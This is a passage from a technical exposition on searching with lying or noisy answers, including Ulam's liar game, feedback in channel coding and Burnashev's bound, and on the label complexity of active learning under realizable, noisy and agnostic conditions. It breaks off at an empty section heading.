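Asking for each of the 20 binary digits twice, and a third time if the answers disagree, could take 41 questions. Andrzej Pelc proved that 25 are enough if the responder may lie once, and *A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie* (Osthus and Watkinson, 2007) gives a short strategy. The questioner first asks for each binary digit once. One number, the favourite, then fits all the answers, and 20 others fit all but one. Question 21 asks whether the secret is in a group made up of the favourite and 11 of the others. If the answer is "no", those 11 would require two lies and drop out. For each of the ten remaining candidates, the responder would already have used the lie, so the next answers must be true and four more questions are enough. If the answer is "yes", the favourite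 and the 11 others in the group remain. The questioner next groups the favourite with 4 of those 11, and then with 1 of those 4. A "no" to either question leaves few enough candidates for bisection to finish in the remaining questions. After two more "yes" answers, only the favourite and one other number are left, and the last two questions separate them.

Adaptivity contributes little to this result, since the first 20 questions don't depend on any answers. For 16 numbers and one lie, the best adaptive strategy takes seven questions, and Theorem of the Day, a website of illustrated theorems, describes seven fixed questions that also work. *The Two-Batch Liar Game over an Arbitrary Channel* (Dumitriu and Spencer, 2005) shows that, for any fixed number of lies, asking the questions in two batches is asymptotically as efficient as choosing each question after seeing the previous answers.

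If the number of permitted lies grows with the number of questions, the questioner may be unable to win. *Three Thresholds for a Liar* (Spencer and Winkler, 1992) studies a game in which the responder may lie in up to a fraction $r$ of the answers. When the responder sees all the questions before answering, the questioner can win with order $\log n$ questions if $r<1/4$, but cannot win for large $n$ if $r>1/4$. If the questions are adaptive, the threshold rises to 1/3. It rises to 1/2 if the lies must also stay within the fraction $r$ at every point in the game, because most of the answers so far are then always true.

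The batch threshold depends on how many of the $q$ questions have different true answers for two numbers. If at most $2rq$ do, the responder can lie on half of them, and the questioner can't tell the two numbers apart. When there are many numbers, some pair must differ on no more than about half of the questions, so the questioner needs $2r<1/2$, or $r<1/4$.

*On Playing “Twenty Questions” with a Liar* (Dhagat, Gács and Winkler, 1991) gives an adaptive strategy that works when less than a third of the answers are lies. The questioner starts with an interval that contains the number if an earlier answer was true, and asks whether the number is in the left half. After a "no", they ask about the right half. Two "no" answers contradict the earlier one, so the questioner discards all three and goes back to the previous interval. At least one of every three discarded answers was a lie, so a responder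 who lies less than a third of the time can't force the questioner to discard everything. With $n$ possible numbers and at most a fraction $r$ of lies, the strategy takes at most $(2\log_2 n+1)/(1-3r)$ questions, rounded up. For a million numbers, that is 59 questions if a tenth of the answers may be lies and 410 if three tenths may be.

These thresholds assume a free choice of questions. Dhagat and colleagues also studied batches in which every question has the form "is it less than $y$?". If a tenth of the answers may be lies, no such batch works for more than ten numbers, however long it is. Only questions about the cut between two neighbouring numbers can separate them, so the responder can keep both possible by picking the cut with the fewest questions and answering "yes" to half of them.

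### Search as communication

A noisy search is equivalent to sending a message over a noisy channel. The message is the target's position, each true answer is a symbol sent, and the experimenter receives the channel's output. Choosing each question based on earlier answers corresponds to feedback, where the sender sees what the receiver got and adjusts the next symbol. A fixed batch of questions corresponds to a code without feedback.

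Claude Shannon proved in 1956 that feedback doesn't increase the capacity of a memoryless channel, one whose errors are independent from one use to the next. So if the experimenter may ask any yes-or-no question, adaptivity cannot improve the leading term $\log_2 n/I(p)$. A batch attains this term if each question asks whether the target is in a randomly chosen half of the positions. The true answers match about a fraction $1-p$ of the $m$ answers received. The answers that a given wrong position would produce match that many with probability only about $2^{-mI(p)}$, so once $m$ is somewhat larger than $\log_2 n/I(p)$, probably none of the $n-1$ wrong positions matches as well. This works for any $p$ below 1/2 because random errors rarely fall in just the places that make two positions look alike. A liar can choose those places, and can therefore defeat every batch with 30% false answers.

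Feedback does make errors much rarer for the same average number of questions. Burnashev showed in 1976 that the best expected number of questions is close to

$$\frac{\log_2 n}{C}+\frac{\log_2(1/\delta)}{C_1},$$

where $C$ is the capacity and $C_1$ is the largest KL divergence between the outputs of two input symbols. Berlin, Nakiboğlu and colleagues, in *A Simple Converse of Burnashev's Reliability Function*, explain the two terms through a scheme by Yamamoto and Itoh. A first block of questions produces a tentative answer. A second block only asks, over and over, whether that answer is right, and if it seems wrong the search starts again. At $p=0.1$ each confirming answer gives 2.54 bits of evidence, compared with the 0.53 bits of information an ordinary answer gives about the position. For a million positions and $\delta=0.001$, the two terms are 38 and 4. Comparisons need 8 questions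 for the second term, since no single comparison can ask "is it exactly here?".

A fixed batch can't concentrate its last questions on one candidate or stop early when the answers are clear. By a standard normal approximation, it would need roughly 80 questions for the same task, about twice the 42 needed with adaptive questions. The advantage of adaptive questions grows when the experimenter wants a very low error probability. Suppose the average number of questions, $m$, is twice $\log_2 n/C$, and $p=0.1$. By Burnashev's result, the error probability with adaptive questions can fall like $2^{-1.27m}$. With a fixed batch of $m$ questions, it can fall no faster than about $2^{-0.07m}$, by the sphere-packing bound, a classical limit on fixed-length codes.

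Most of this gain comes from choosing when to stop. According to *Why block length and delay behave differently if feedback is present*, feedback hardly improves reliability when the length is fixed. *Sequential Transmission Over Binary Asymmetric Channels With Feedback* (2021) cites an example by Polyanskiy and colleagues in which the symbols are fixed in advance and the sender uses feedback only to know when to stop. Reaching 90% of capacity took fewer than 200 symbols on average, while the best fixed-length code needed at least 3,100 even with full feedback.

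*A Tight Second-Order Converse Bound for Variable-Length Feedback Codes* (Yavas, 2026) lets us estimate how much a scheme can gain by adapting its questions as well as its stopping time. With an average of $N$ questions and a fixed failure probability, the best adaptive scheme loses about $(C/C_1)\log_2 N$ bits to noise and confirmation. The best known general scheme that adapts only its stopping time loses about $\log_2 N$ bits. At $p=0.1$ and $N=1{,}000$, the difference is about 8 bits, or 15 questions. It is still unknown whether a better stopping-only scheme could close this gap.

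When only comparisons are allowed, adaptivity helps far more, as it did for thresholds. For a million positions, a fixed batch needs over a million questions, one at every boundary, even if every answer is correct. The adaptive search needs about 46 when a tenth of the answers are wrong.

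## Choosing which examples to label when the labels are correct

In pool-based learning, the learner has many unlabelled inputs and chooses which ones to have labelled, and only the labels it requests are counted. Hanneke (2014), in *Theory of Disagreement-Based Active Learning*, notes that methods for making this choice have saved labels in many applications, saved none in just as many, and sometimes done worse than picking examples at random. Theory can explain much of this variation even in the realizable case, where every label is correct and some hypothesis in the class fits them all.

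For thresholds, choosing which examples to label exponentially reduces the number of labels needed, because sorting the points shows which one is in the middle. Most classes have no such ordering. For example, if the inputs are points in a plane and the system returns 1 on one side of an unknown line, no single ordering of the points works for every possible line.

In *Improving Generalization with Active Learning* (1994), Cohn, Atlas and Ladner proposed a method that doesn't need the points to have an order. The learner draws points from the pool at random, one at a time, and keeps track of the version space. If the surviving hypotheses disagree about a point, the learner requests its label and discards the hypotheses that got it wrong. If they all agree, it records their shared label without requesting one. For example, if every line that separates the known 1s from the known 0s puts a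 new point on the same side, the learner doesn't need to request that point's label.

The labels that the learner records without requesting them are always correct, because the true hypothesis is always among the surviving hypotheses. After going through $m$ points, the learner has the same $m$ labels as a passive learner that requested all of them. It therefore never needs to request more labels than a passive learner that returns any hypothesis consistent with its labels.

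When a threshold determines the labels, a point needs a label only if it is closer to the threshold than every earlier point on its side. Among the first $k$ points, at most two are the closest on their side, and the $k$-th point is equally likely to be any of the $k$, so it needs a label with probability at most $2/k$. Over a pool of 3,689 points, this adds up to at most 18 labels on average, compared with 12 for binary search.

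### How fast the disagreement shrinks

The method saves labels only if the region where the survivors disagree shrinks as they approach the truth. The disagreement coefficient $\theta$ measures how well it does so. Let $B(r)$ be the set of hypotheses with error at most $r$, and let $\mathrm{DIS}(B(r))$ be the set of inputs on which at least two of them disagree. Then

$$\theta = \sup_{r>0}\frac{P(\mathrm{DIS}(B(r)))}{r}.$$

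A learner that stops at error $\epsilon$ need only consider $r \ge \epsilon$, so $\theta$ is at most $1/\epsilon$. For thresholds with uniform inputs, the hypotheses with error at most $r$ have thresholds within $r$ of the true one. They disagree only on an interval of width at most $2r$, so $\theta$ is at most 2.

To see how $\theta$ determines the number of labels, suppose the survivors disagree on a region of probability $D$ and the learner requests labels at random points inside it. Hypotheses with error at most $D/(2\theta)$ disagree on a region of probability at most $D/2$. To halve the region, it is therefore enough to eliminate every survivor with a larger error. Such a survivor is wrong only inside the region, because outside it all survivors agree with the truth. A random point in the region therefore exposes it with probability at least $1/(2\theta)$, and it escapes $m$ points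 with probability at most $e^{-m/(2\theta)}$. If the class has $|H|$ hypotheses and the learner halves the region $K$ times, the chance that any bad survivor ever escapes falls to $\delta$ when each phase uses

$$m = 2\theta\ln\frac{K|H|}{\delta}$$

labels.

In an infinite class, the VC dimension $d$ replaces $\ln|H|$, so each phase needs about $\theta d$ labels. After $\log_2(1/\epsilon)$ phases, the region has probability $\epsilon$, so every remaining hypothesis has error at most $\epsilon$. The total is of order $\theta d\log(1/\epsilon)$, ignoring smaller logarithmic factors, compared with $d/\epsilon$ for passive learning. The constants in this argument are larger than necessary. For 1,000 evenly spaced thresholds, with $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.05$, it gives 49 labels in each of ten phases, or 490 in all, although the method typically needs fewer than 20.

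A linear separator splits the inputs with a flat boundary. In $d$ dimensions, separators through the origin have VC dimension $d$. If the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, two such boundaries at an angle $\alpha$ disagree on a fraction $\alpha/\pi$ of them. Hypotheses with error at most $r$ are therefore tilted by at most $\pi r$ from the true boundary, and they disagree only in a band extending about $\pi r$ to either side of it. In high dimensions, most of the sphere lies within about $1/\sqrt d$ of any such boundary, so the band has probability about $2.5\sqrt{d}\,r$. This makes $\theta$ of order $\sqrt d$.

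For $d=100$, $\theta$ is about 25. Ignoring constants, the bound is then 25,000 labels at $\epsilon=0.001$, compared with 100,000 for passive learning. At $\epsilon=10^{-6}$, it is 50,000 labels, compared with 100 million.

For intervals, the coefficient depends on the width of the true interval. Suppose the inputs are uniform and the true interval has width $w$. A hypothesis with error $r$ below $w$ must have both ends within $r$ of the true ones, so the disagreement covers at most a fraction $4r$ of the inputs. Once $r$ exceeds $w$, a hypothesis can miss the true interval entirely and put a tiny one anywhere else, so the disagreement covers every input. The coefficient is therefore the larger of 4 and $1/w$, which is 4 for an interval of width 0.25 and 100 for one of width 0.01. If the interval is barely wider than $\epsilon$, or empty, the coefficient is about $1/\epsilon$ and there is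 no saving in labels. No other method would do better on the narrow interval, since finding it takes about $1/\epsilon$ labels.

### The star number

The disagreement coefficient depends on the target and on the distribution of inputs. Hanneke and Yang found that the star number, which depends only on the class, determines whether choosing examples can save many labels in the worst case.

A star consists of a central hypothesis and several outer hypotheses, each paired with a different input. Each outer hypothesis disagrees with the central one on its own input and agrees with it on the inputs paired with the others. The star number $s$ is the largest number of outer hypotheses that a star in the class can have, or infinity if there is no limit. If "always 0" is added to the needle-in-a-haystack class, the class forms a star with "always 0" at the centre and the needles as the outer hypotheses.

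Thresholds have star number 2. One input can lie on each side of the central threshold, but if two inputs are on the same side, moving the threshold past the farther one also changes the outcome at the nearer one. Intervals have an infinite star number because, however many points there are, each can have a tiny interval that contains only that point. Lines in the plane also have an infinite star number, because if the points lie on a circle, a line can separate any one of them from the rest. A modest assumption can make the star number finite. For example, if the inputs run from 0 to 1 and every interval in the class has width at least 0.1, the star number is between 20 and 22.

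Let $\Lambda(\epsilon)$ be the number of labels that the best method needs for the worst target and the worst distribution of inputs. For an infinite class, up to constant factors, Hanneke and Yang prove that

$$\max\left\{\min\left(s,\tfrac1\epsilon\right),\,d,\,\log\tfrac1\epsilon\right\} \;\lesssim\; \Lambda(\epsilon) \;\lesssim\; \min\left\{s,\tfrac d\epsilon\right\}\log\tfrac1\epsilon.$$

The label complexity of every infinite class grows either like $\log(1/\epsilon)$, if the star number is finite, or like $1/\epsilon$, as in passive learning, if the star number is infinite.

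The $1/\epsilon$ in the lower bound comes from large stars. Suppose $\epsilon=0.001$ and a star has 499 lines, with its 499 inputs equally likely and no others possible. Each outer hypothesis differs from the centre on slightly more than $2\epsilon$ of the inputs, so no answer is within $\epsilon$ of both. If a learner requests half of the labels and they all match the centre, it still can't tell the centre from the roughly 250 outer hypotheses whose inputs it hasn't tested. If it answers with the centre, it fails whenever one of those hypotheses is true.

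Hanneke and Yang also show that the largest value of $\theta$, over all targets and distributions, is exactly the smaller of $s$ and $1/\epsilon$. Several other measures introduced for different algorithms have the same worst-case value.

### Picking the most useful points

A learner with a large pool can see how the inputs are distributed, so a bound for the worst distribution may be too pessimistic. For example, linear separators through the origin have an infinite star number in three or more dimensions, but they can be learned from few labels when the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere. Dasgupta's splitting index, from 2005, is defined for a particular distribution. It also accounts for the benefit of choosing well among the points where the surviving hypotheses disagree, while the method of Cohn and colleagues queries any such point.

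The splitting index concerns pairs of surviving hypotheses that disagree on more than a fraction $\Delta$ of the inputs. A label eliminates a pair if it refutes at least one of its hypotheses. The index is the largest $\rho$ for which the learner can always find a point whose label, whether 0 or 1, eliminates at least a fraction $\rho$ of the pairs. This must hold for every $\Delta$ down to $\epsilon$, among hypotheses within $4\Delta$ of the target. A second number, $\tau$, is the probability that a random input is such a point. Rarer points may split the pairs better, but the learner needs a larger pool to find them.

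Each well-chosen label eliminates at least a fraction $\rho$ of the remaining pairs of hypotheses, so eliminating $Q$ pairs takes about $(\ln Q)/\rho$ labels. With a fine enough grid of hypotheses, $\ln Q$ is roughly $d\log(1/\epsilon)$. The learner first eliminates pairs that disagree on more than half of the inputs, then those that disagree on more than a quarter, and so on down to $\epsilon$. The total is about $d/\rho$ labels, times logarithmic factors.

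For separators through the origin on a sphere, there is always a point whose label eliminates a constant fraction of the bad hypotheses. A learner that picks such points needs roughly $\sqrt d$ times fewer labels than the bound for the method of Cohn and colleagues, or about 10 times fewer for $d=100$. For the empty interval, $\rho$ is only about $\epsilon$, because each label can rule out only the few narrow intervals that contain the point. Even the best choice of points therefore doesn't reduce the number of labels needed.

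### Finding a good hypothesis and certifying it

Balcan, Hanneke and Wortman argue in *The True Sample Complexity of Active Learning* that many of the $1/\epsilon$ lower bounds give the number of labels a learner needs both to find a good hypothesis and to prove that its error is at most $\epsilon$. Finding a good hypothesis without proving this can take far fewer labels.

The main example is the interval. The learner searches as before, at random until a label is 1 and then by bisection. If the budget runs out before a 1 appears, it answers "always 0". For an interval of width 0.01 and an error of one in a million, the search takes about 140 labels, 100 to find a point inside and 20 for each end. If the interval is empty, "always 0" is correct from the start. For any fixed target, the number of labels therefore grows only like $\log(1/\epsilon)$.

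But seeing 140 zeros doesn't establish that the learner's answer is this good. An interval of width 0.001 would produce the same 140 zeros 87% of the time, and "always 0" would then have an error of 0.001, a thousand times the target. Ruling out every interval wider than $\epsilon$ takes order $1/\epsilon$ labels. For a threshold, two labels are enough to certify an answer, a 0 just below it and a 1 just above it. Hanneke and Yang generalize this by showing that someone who already knows the target needs at most $s$ labels to prove its labels on a large pool to a sceptic, and for some targets and pools exactly $s$.

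Balcan and colleagues show that finding an accurate classifier often takes fewer labels than certifying that it is accurate. For any class with finite VC dimension and any distribution, some active learner needs a number of labels that grows more slowly than $1/\epsilon$ for every fixed target. For unions of intervals, decision trees with uniformly distributed inputs, and linear separators on a sphere, including those that do not pass through the origin, the number grows only as a power of $\log(1/\epsilon)$. In their proof, they divide the class into parts that are each easier to learn. Intervals, for example, can be divided into the empty interval and all the others. They then run a learner on each part and compare the resulting classifiers by requesting labels at points where they disagree.

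An exponential saving isn't always possible, even in a class of VC dimension 1. Balcan and colleagues construct an infinite tree in which each hypothesis gives 1 along a single path from the root and 0 everywhere else. At each level, the learner has to find the one child that continues the path, and each label of 0 rules out at most one child. With enough children at each level, learning takes at least order $1/\sqrt\epsilon$ labels for arbitrarily small $\epsilon$, and other versions of the tree come arbitrarily close to $1/\epsilon$.

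The objection doesn't affect Hanneke and Yang's lower bound, in which the worst target may change with $\epsilon$. For every $\epsilon$ there is an interval just wide enough that missing it would exceed the allowed error, and a learner needs about $1/\epsilon$ labels to find it. Balcan and colleagues instead fix the interval first and let $\epsilon$ shrink, so the number of labels needed to find it stays constant. They acknowledge that their distinction disappears if a bound may not depend on the target. An experimenter doesn't know the target, so they can't use the smaller label count to decide when to stop. That count is useful mainly when a wrong answer does little harm, or when someone will notice the errors later.

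### How the error falls for a fixed system

Balcan and colleagues left open which classes allow exponential savings in their sense. Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Rates for Active Learning*, answered this by fixing the target and the distribution and asking how fast the expected error falls as the number of labels $n$ grows. They found that every class belongs to one of four groups, whereas earlier work had found three for passive learning.

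| Example | Error with chosen labels | Error with random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds on the integers | Falls as fast as one likes | Exponential, like $e^{-n}$ |
| Thresholds or intervals on the real line | Exponential, like $e^{-n}$ | Like $1/n$ |
| Linear separators in the plane | Faster than $1/n$, but sometimes only barely | Like $1/n$ |
| All functions on an infinite set | Can be arbitrarily slow | Can be arbitrarily slow |

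A class's group depends on whether certain infinite trees exist for it. A Littlestone tree has an input at each node and a branch for each outcome, and each finite path must fit some hypothesis in the class. The first group consists of the classes with no infinite Littlestone tree. It includes integer thresholds, because only finitely many candidates remain once the learner has seen a 0 and a 1, but not real thresholds, because bisection can go on forever and so produces an infinite tree.

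A star tree has a star at each node, with more inputs at each level, and each branch leads to the hypotheses that differ from the centre on one particular input. Classes with an infinite Littlestone tree but no infinite star tree allow exponential rates. Intervals are in this group, although their star number is infinite, because after the first label of 1 only two threshold problems remain, one for each end, with a combined star number of 4. Linear separators have an infinite star tree, so under some distributions their error cannot fall much faster than $1/n$, even though they are easy to learn on a sphere. The last group consists of classes with a third kind of infinite tree, in which the node at level $k$ holds $k$ inputs that can have any combination of labels.

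The theorem is hard to use for planning experiments. An exponential rate means the error is at most $Ce^{-cn}$, where $C$ and $c$ may depend on the target and the distribution. An interval of width 0.0001 can be learned at an exponential rate, but a learner would typically use thousands of labels before the error began to fall. The theorem also puts no limit on the size of the unlabelled pool.

### One hypothesis for several populations

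A hospital group may want one diagnostic rule with an error of at most $\epsilon$ at each of its $k$ hospitals, whose patients follow different distributions. The best earlier bound on the number of labels was of order $\theta_{\max}dk\log(1/\epsilon)$, where $\theta_{\max}$ is the largest disagreement coefficient among the $k$ distributions. In *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning*, Zhang and Zhou (2025) reduce this to order $\theta_{\max}(d+k)\log(1/\epsilon)$ and prove that the new bound is optimal up to logarithmic factors. For $d=100$ and $k=50$, the change from $dk$ to $d+k$ reduces that factor from 5,000 to 150.

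Pooling all the patients and learning a single rule for the mixture doesn't achieve this. To guarantee an error of $\epsilon$ at every hospital, the learner would need an error of $\epsilon/k$ on the mixture, and the mixture's disagreement coefficient can be $k$ times as large as any single hospital's. Zhang and Zhou's learner instead shrinks the version space in phases, as in the derivation above. Within a phase, it finds a hypothesis that does well on average over the hospitals that don't yet have a good one. A low average error means the hypothesis does well at a constant fraction of them, so the learner sets those hospitals aside and repeats with the rest. The number of labels needed is proportional to $d$ for learning and to $k$ for checking, so the total grows with $d + k$ rather than $dk$.

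Zhang and Zhou also prove a bound of order $s\log(1/\epsilon)$ that doesn't depend on what the distributions are, and depends on their number only through smaller logarithmic factors. The bound still holds when a few labels are wrong, as long as the best hypothesis has an error of at most $\epsilon/(100(d+k))$ on every distribution. Such a bound with wrong labels was new even for a single distribution.

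## Choosing which examples to label when labels are noisy or the model is wrong

If some labels are false, or no hypothesis fits the system perfectly, the method of Cohn and colleagues may discard the best hypothesis in the class. It may then never reach that hypothesis, even with unlimited labels (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008, *Importance Weighted Active Learning*). Later methods keep every hypothesis that isn't clearly worse than the best one so far. They can still reduce the number of labels needed, but in the worst case only by a constant factor.

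### The coin argument

This follows from an argument about a coin that Kääriäinen introduced in *Active Learning in the Non-Realizable Case* (2006). Suppose a coin lands heads with probability either $1/2+\gamma$ or $1/2-\gamma$, and we have to decide which. The KL divergence between the two cases is about $8\gamma^2$, so the bound for two close hypotheses requires a number of tosses proportional to $1/\gamma^2$. Being right 95% of the time takes at least 33 tosses on average if $\gamma$ is 0.1, and at least about 3,300 if $\gamma$ is 0.01.

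A learner can face the same problem. Suppose a fraction $w$ of the inputs forms a group, and each hypothesis in the class labels the whole group 1 or the whole group 0. Labels inside the group are 1 with probability $1/2+\gamma$ or $1/2-\gamma$, and labels outside it have no noise. The best hypothesis gives the group its more common label and has error $\beta = w(1/2-\gamma)$. Choosing the other label adds $2\gamma w$ to the error. If that is more than $\epsilon$, the learner has to find out which label is more common in the group, and each label it requests there gives the same information as one toss of the coin.

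The hardest case is a lean just large enough to matter, $\gamma \approx \epsilon/2w$. When the lean is small, $w$ is about $2\beta$, so $\gamma$ is about $\epsilon/4\beta$ and the number of labels needed is of order $\beta^2/\epsilon^2$. An adaptive learner can request labels only from the group, but each label is still no more informative than one toss of a coin with that lean.

### One coin for each dimension

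Beygelzimer and colleagues strengthened this bound to order $d\beta^2/\epsilon^2$, where $d$ is the VC dimension. They take $d$ inputs that the class can label in every possible way. One has probability $1-w$ and always returns 1. The other $d-1$ share the remaining probability $w$ equally, and each returns its more likely label with probability $1/2+\gamma$. The more likely label can differ between inputs. With $w = 2(\beta+2\epsilon)$ and $\gamma = 2\epsilon/w$, the best hypothesis has error $w(1/2-\gamma) = \beta$.

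Getting every coin wrong would add $2\gamma w = 4\epsilon$ to the error, so the learner must get more than three quarters of them right to keep the added error below $\epsilon$. Tosses of one coin give no information about another, and each coin takes order $1/\gamma^2$ tosses, so the total is order $d\beta^2/\epsilon^2$. Concentrating the tosses on a few coins doesn't help. If the total is a small enough multiple of $(d-1)/\gamma^2$, at least three quarters of the coins get too few tosses, and the learner is wrong about each of those at least a third of the time.

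A passive learner needs order $d\beta/\epsilon^2$ examples on the same system, because only a fraction $w$ of random examples land on coins and the rest land on the input whose label is obvious. *On Agnostic PAC Learning in the Small Error Regime* attributes a passive bound that gives the same figure to Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy. Under this bound, the excess error after $m$ examples is at least of order $\sqrt{\beta d/m}$, and setting this equal to $\epsilon$ gives $m = d\beta/\epsilon^2$.

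With $\beta = 0.1$, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and 100 coins, $w$ is 0.24 and each coin shows its more common side 58% of the time. A learner that goes by the majority needs about 16 labels per coin, or 1,600 in all, to get three quarters of the coins right on average. A passive learner needs about 6,800 examples to collect that many labels. At $\epsilon = 0.001$, the first learner needs about 118,000 labels and the passive learner about 580,000 examples. The saving grows only from 4.2-fold to 4.9-fold, and for this system it cannot exceed 5-fold. In order notation, the ratio of the two bounds is $1/\beta$, or 10, for any $\epsilon$. In the threshold problem without noise, the same change in $\epsilon$ raises the saving from about 15-fold to 100-fold.

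If $\beta$ is much smaller than $\epsilon$, the coins add almost nothing to the number of labels needed, because $\beta^2/\epsilon^2$ is tiny. A learner with a favourable class can therefore still use exponentially fewer labels until its excess error is down to about $\beta$. For example, if the best threshold is wrong on one input in 1,000, reaching an excess error of 0.01 takes nearly as few labels as it would without noise. The number of labels begins to grow quadratically in $1/\epsilon$ when the learner tries to reduce its excess error much below 0.001.

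### When noise does less damage

The coin argument requires inputs whose labels are nearly fair coin tosses. Hanneke and Yang compare several noise models that limit how common such inputs can be.

Under bounded noise, or Massart noise, the best possible rule is in the class and each label is false with probability at most $p$, where $p$ is below 1/2. Every coin is then biased by at least $1/2-p$, so the number of tosses needed per coin doesn't depend on $\epsilon$. For classes with a finite star number, such as thresholds, the label complexity still grows only like a power of $\log(1/\epsilon)$. Noise multiplies it by about $1/(1-2p)^2$, which is 1.6 at $p=0.1$ and 100 at $p=0.45$.

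Under Tsybakov noise, leans can be arbitrarily close to zero, but the fraction of inputs with a lean below $\gamma$ is at most of order $\gamma^{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}$, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1 and a larger $\alpha$ means less noise. For example, $\alpha = 1/2$ when the inputs are doses and the probability of a reaction rises steadily through 1/2 at the threshold, so that at distance $x$ above the threshold it is $1/2+x$.

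A guess that is off by $\Delta$ gives the less likely label to every dose between the guess and the true threshold. This adds $2x$ to the chance of an error at distance $x$ from the threshold, which totals $\Delta^2$ over the whole stretch. The learner therefore only needs to get within $\sqrt\epsilon$ of the threshold. At that distance the lean is also $\sqrt\epsilon$, so finding its direction takes order $1/\epsilon$ labels. Only a fraction $\sqrt\epsilon$ of random examples land in that stretch, so a passive learner needs order $1/\epsilon^{1.5}$. At $\epsilon = 0.0001$, ignoring constants, an active learner needs 10,000 labels and a passive one needs 1,000,000. This saving is much smaller than the exponential one, but it keeps growing as $\epsilon$ falls.

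Hanneke and Yang prove bounds of this kind for every class with finite VC dimension. The table shows how the number of labels grows as $\epsilon$ falls. It omits logarithmic factors except in the bounded-noise row.

| Fraction of inputs with lean below $\gamma$ | Chosen labels, finite star number | Chosen labels, infinite star number | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, for small $\gamma$ (bounded noise) | Power of $\log(1/\epsilon)$ | $1/\epsilon$ | $1/\epsilon$ |
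| $\gamma^3$ ($\alpha = 3/4$) | $1/\epsilon^{0.5}$ | $1/\epsilon$ | $1/\epsilon^{1.25}$ |
| $\gamma$ ($\alpha = 1/2$) | $1/\epsilon$ | $1/\epsilon$ | $1/\epsilon^{1.5}$ |
| $\gamma^{1/3}$ ($\alpha = 1/4$) | $1/\epsilon^{1.5}$ | $1/\epsilon^{1.5}$ | $1/\epsilon^{1.75}$ |

The two middle columns agree once $\alpha$ is 1/2 or less. In this high-noise range, all classes with the same VC dimension need about the same number of labels. For example, thresholds and needles in an infinite haystack both have VC dimension 1, and with enough noise the large difference in how many labels they need almost disappears. Finding a needle never takes more than order $1/\epsilon$ labels, and noise alone makes that many necessary for either class. Hanneke and Yang call this surprising because earlier bounds for noisy labels had kept the distinction between easy and hard classes.

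Their method stops requesting labels for inputs that are too noisy to justify them. It divides the inputs into small cells in which the best rule is almost always constant, and requests labels for different points in a cell until the majority label is clear. A cell with a lean of 0.01 could require thousands of labels, but giving it the wrong label would add only 2% of the cell's probability to the error. The learner therefore drops a cell that needs too many labels, and it lowers this limit as it processes more data. It then treats the majority labels as correct and passes them to the method of Cohn and colleagues.

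These results depend on the class containing the best possible rule. The weaker Bernstein class condition requires only that hypotheses with nearly the lowest error in the class also make nearly the same predictions. The two assumptions give the same sample complexity for passive learning, up to a logarithmic factor, but not for active learning. Hanneke and Yang give examples in which, under the weaker condition, choosing which examples to label reduces the number of labels needed by at most a constant and a logarithmic factor.

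### What every class gains

The agnostic lower bound of order $d\beta^2/\epsilon^2$ allowed for saving a factor of about $1/\beta$ in every class, but for almost twenty years no general method was known to achieve this. The usual approach was to request labels wherever the remaining hypotheses disagreed. Two hypotheses with error $\beta$ may be wrong on different inputs, so a remaining hypothesis can differ from the best one on about $2\beta$ of the inputs. The region of disagreement can then have probability $2\beta\theta$, where $\theta$ is the disagreement coefficient. If a learner needs as many labels within this region as a passive learner would, it needs about $\theta d\beta^2/\epsilon^2$ in all.

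With $\beta = 0.1$, the saving disappears once $\theta$ reaches about 5. For linear separators on a sphere in 100 dimensions, $\theta$ is about 25, so the bound guaranteed no saving. It also guaranteed none for intervals in the worst case. Hanneke and Yang could remove the extra factor if the class contained the best possible rule, but they left the agnostic case open.

Hanneke (2025), in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning*, settled the question for the leading term, the part that dominates as $\epsilon$ shrinks with $\beta$ fixed. He gives a general algorithm whose leading term, for every class, is proportional to $\beta$ times the passive sample complexity. Neither the disagreement coefficient nor any similar measure appears in that term. The term is therefore of order $d\beta^2/\epsilon^2$, which matches the lower bound that Beygelzimer and colleagues proved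 with coins.

The theorem doesn't restore the exponential saving, and the constant factor, $1/\beta$, is small when the best hypothesis is poor (only 3.3 when $\beta$ is 0.3). Lower-order terms can also dominate at realistic values of $\epsilon$. An agnostic learner must handle noiseless systems too, so its worst-case label complexity includes the labels needed for a needle-in-a-haystack search, which number at least on the order of $1/\epsilon$ if the star number is infinite.

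For intervals with $\beta = 0.01$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, ignoring constant factors, passive learning needs 20,000 labels. Active learning needs 200 for the leading term and at least 1,000 more for the search, so it reduces the number of labels by a factor of at most about 17, not the 100 that the leading terms alone would give. The search needs more labels than the leading term until $\beta$ exceeds roughly $\sqrt\epsilon$.

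### When the model is wrong

The agnostic bound applies even if the labels involve no chance. Suppose every photograph in a group has a definite label, but the hypotheses use only features that all the photographs share. If 51% of the labels are 1 and the others are 0, labeling a random photograph is again equivalent to tossing a slightly biased coin. More careful annotators wouldn't help, because every label is already correct. Hanneke and Yang note that Kääriäinen had earlier argued that deterministic labels don't remove the need for extra labels to increase confidence.

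A richer class might help by separating photographs that the old one treated alike. This lowers $\beta$ but usually raises $d$. If a new class halves $\beta$ and doubles $d$, the passive bound $d\beta/\epsilon^2$ doesn't change, while the leading term for active learning, $d\beta^2/\epsilon^2$, falls by half. Improving the model is therefore more worthwhile when the learner chooses which examples to label, as long as the lower-order terms stay small.

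A learner with a wrong model may also stop testing the inputs that would reveal the error, as when bisection settled on a threshold at 0.3 for a system that returned 1 only between 0.3 and 0.6. Beygelzimer and colleagues prevent this with a learner that requests a point's label with some probability $q$ and counts each requested label $1/q$ times. On average, each point then counts once, even if $q$ varies between points.

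Suppose the learner in the example requests the label of each point above 0.6 with probability 0.1. Of 100 random points, about 40 lie there, so it requests about four of their labels and counts each one ten times. All four are 0, so they add about 40 errors to the threshold at 0.3. The points between 0.3 and 0.6 add only about 30 errors to "always 0", so with enough data the learner finds the better hypothesis. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that this happens for any finite class and any system if the probability of a request never falls below some fixed positive value. The weighting makes the estimate noisier, because a few heavily weighted labels can dominate it.

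They also suggest setting $q$ at each point to the largest difference in loss between any two surviving hypotheses, where the loss measures how bad a prediction is. This works for graded predictions as well as yes-or-no ones. After $T$ points, if the disagreement coefficient is moderate, the learner has requested about $\beta T$ labels plus a number that grows like $\sqrt T$. The $\beta T$ term is unavoidable, because a passive learner with $T$ labels can reach an excess error of about $\sqrt{d\beta/T}$, and the lower bound $d\beta^2/\epsilon^2$ for that same error equals $\beta T$.

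### Ways round the bound

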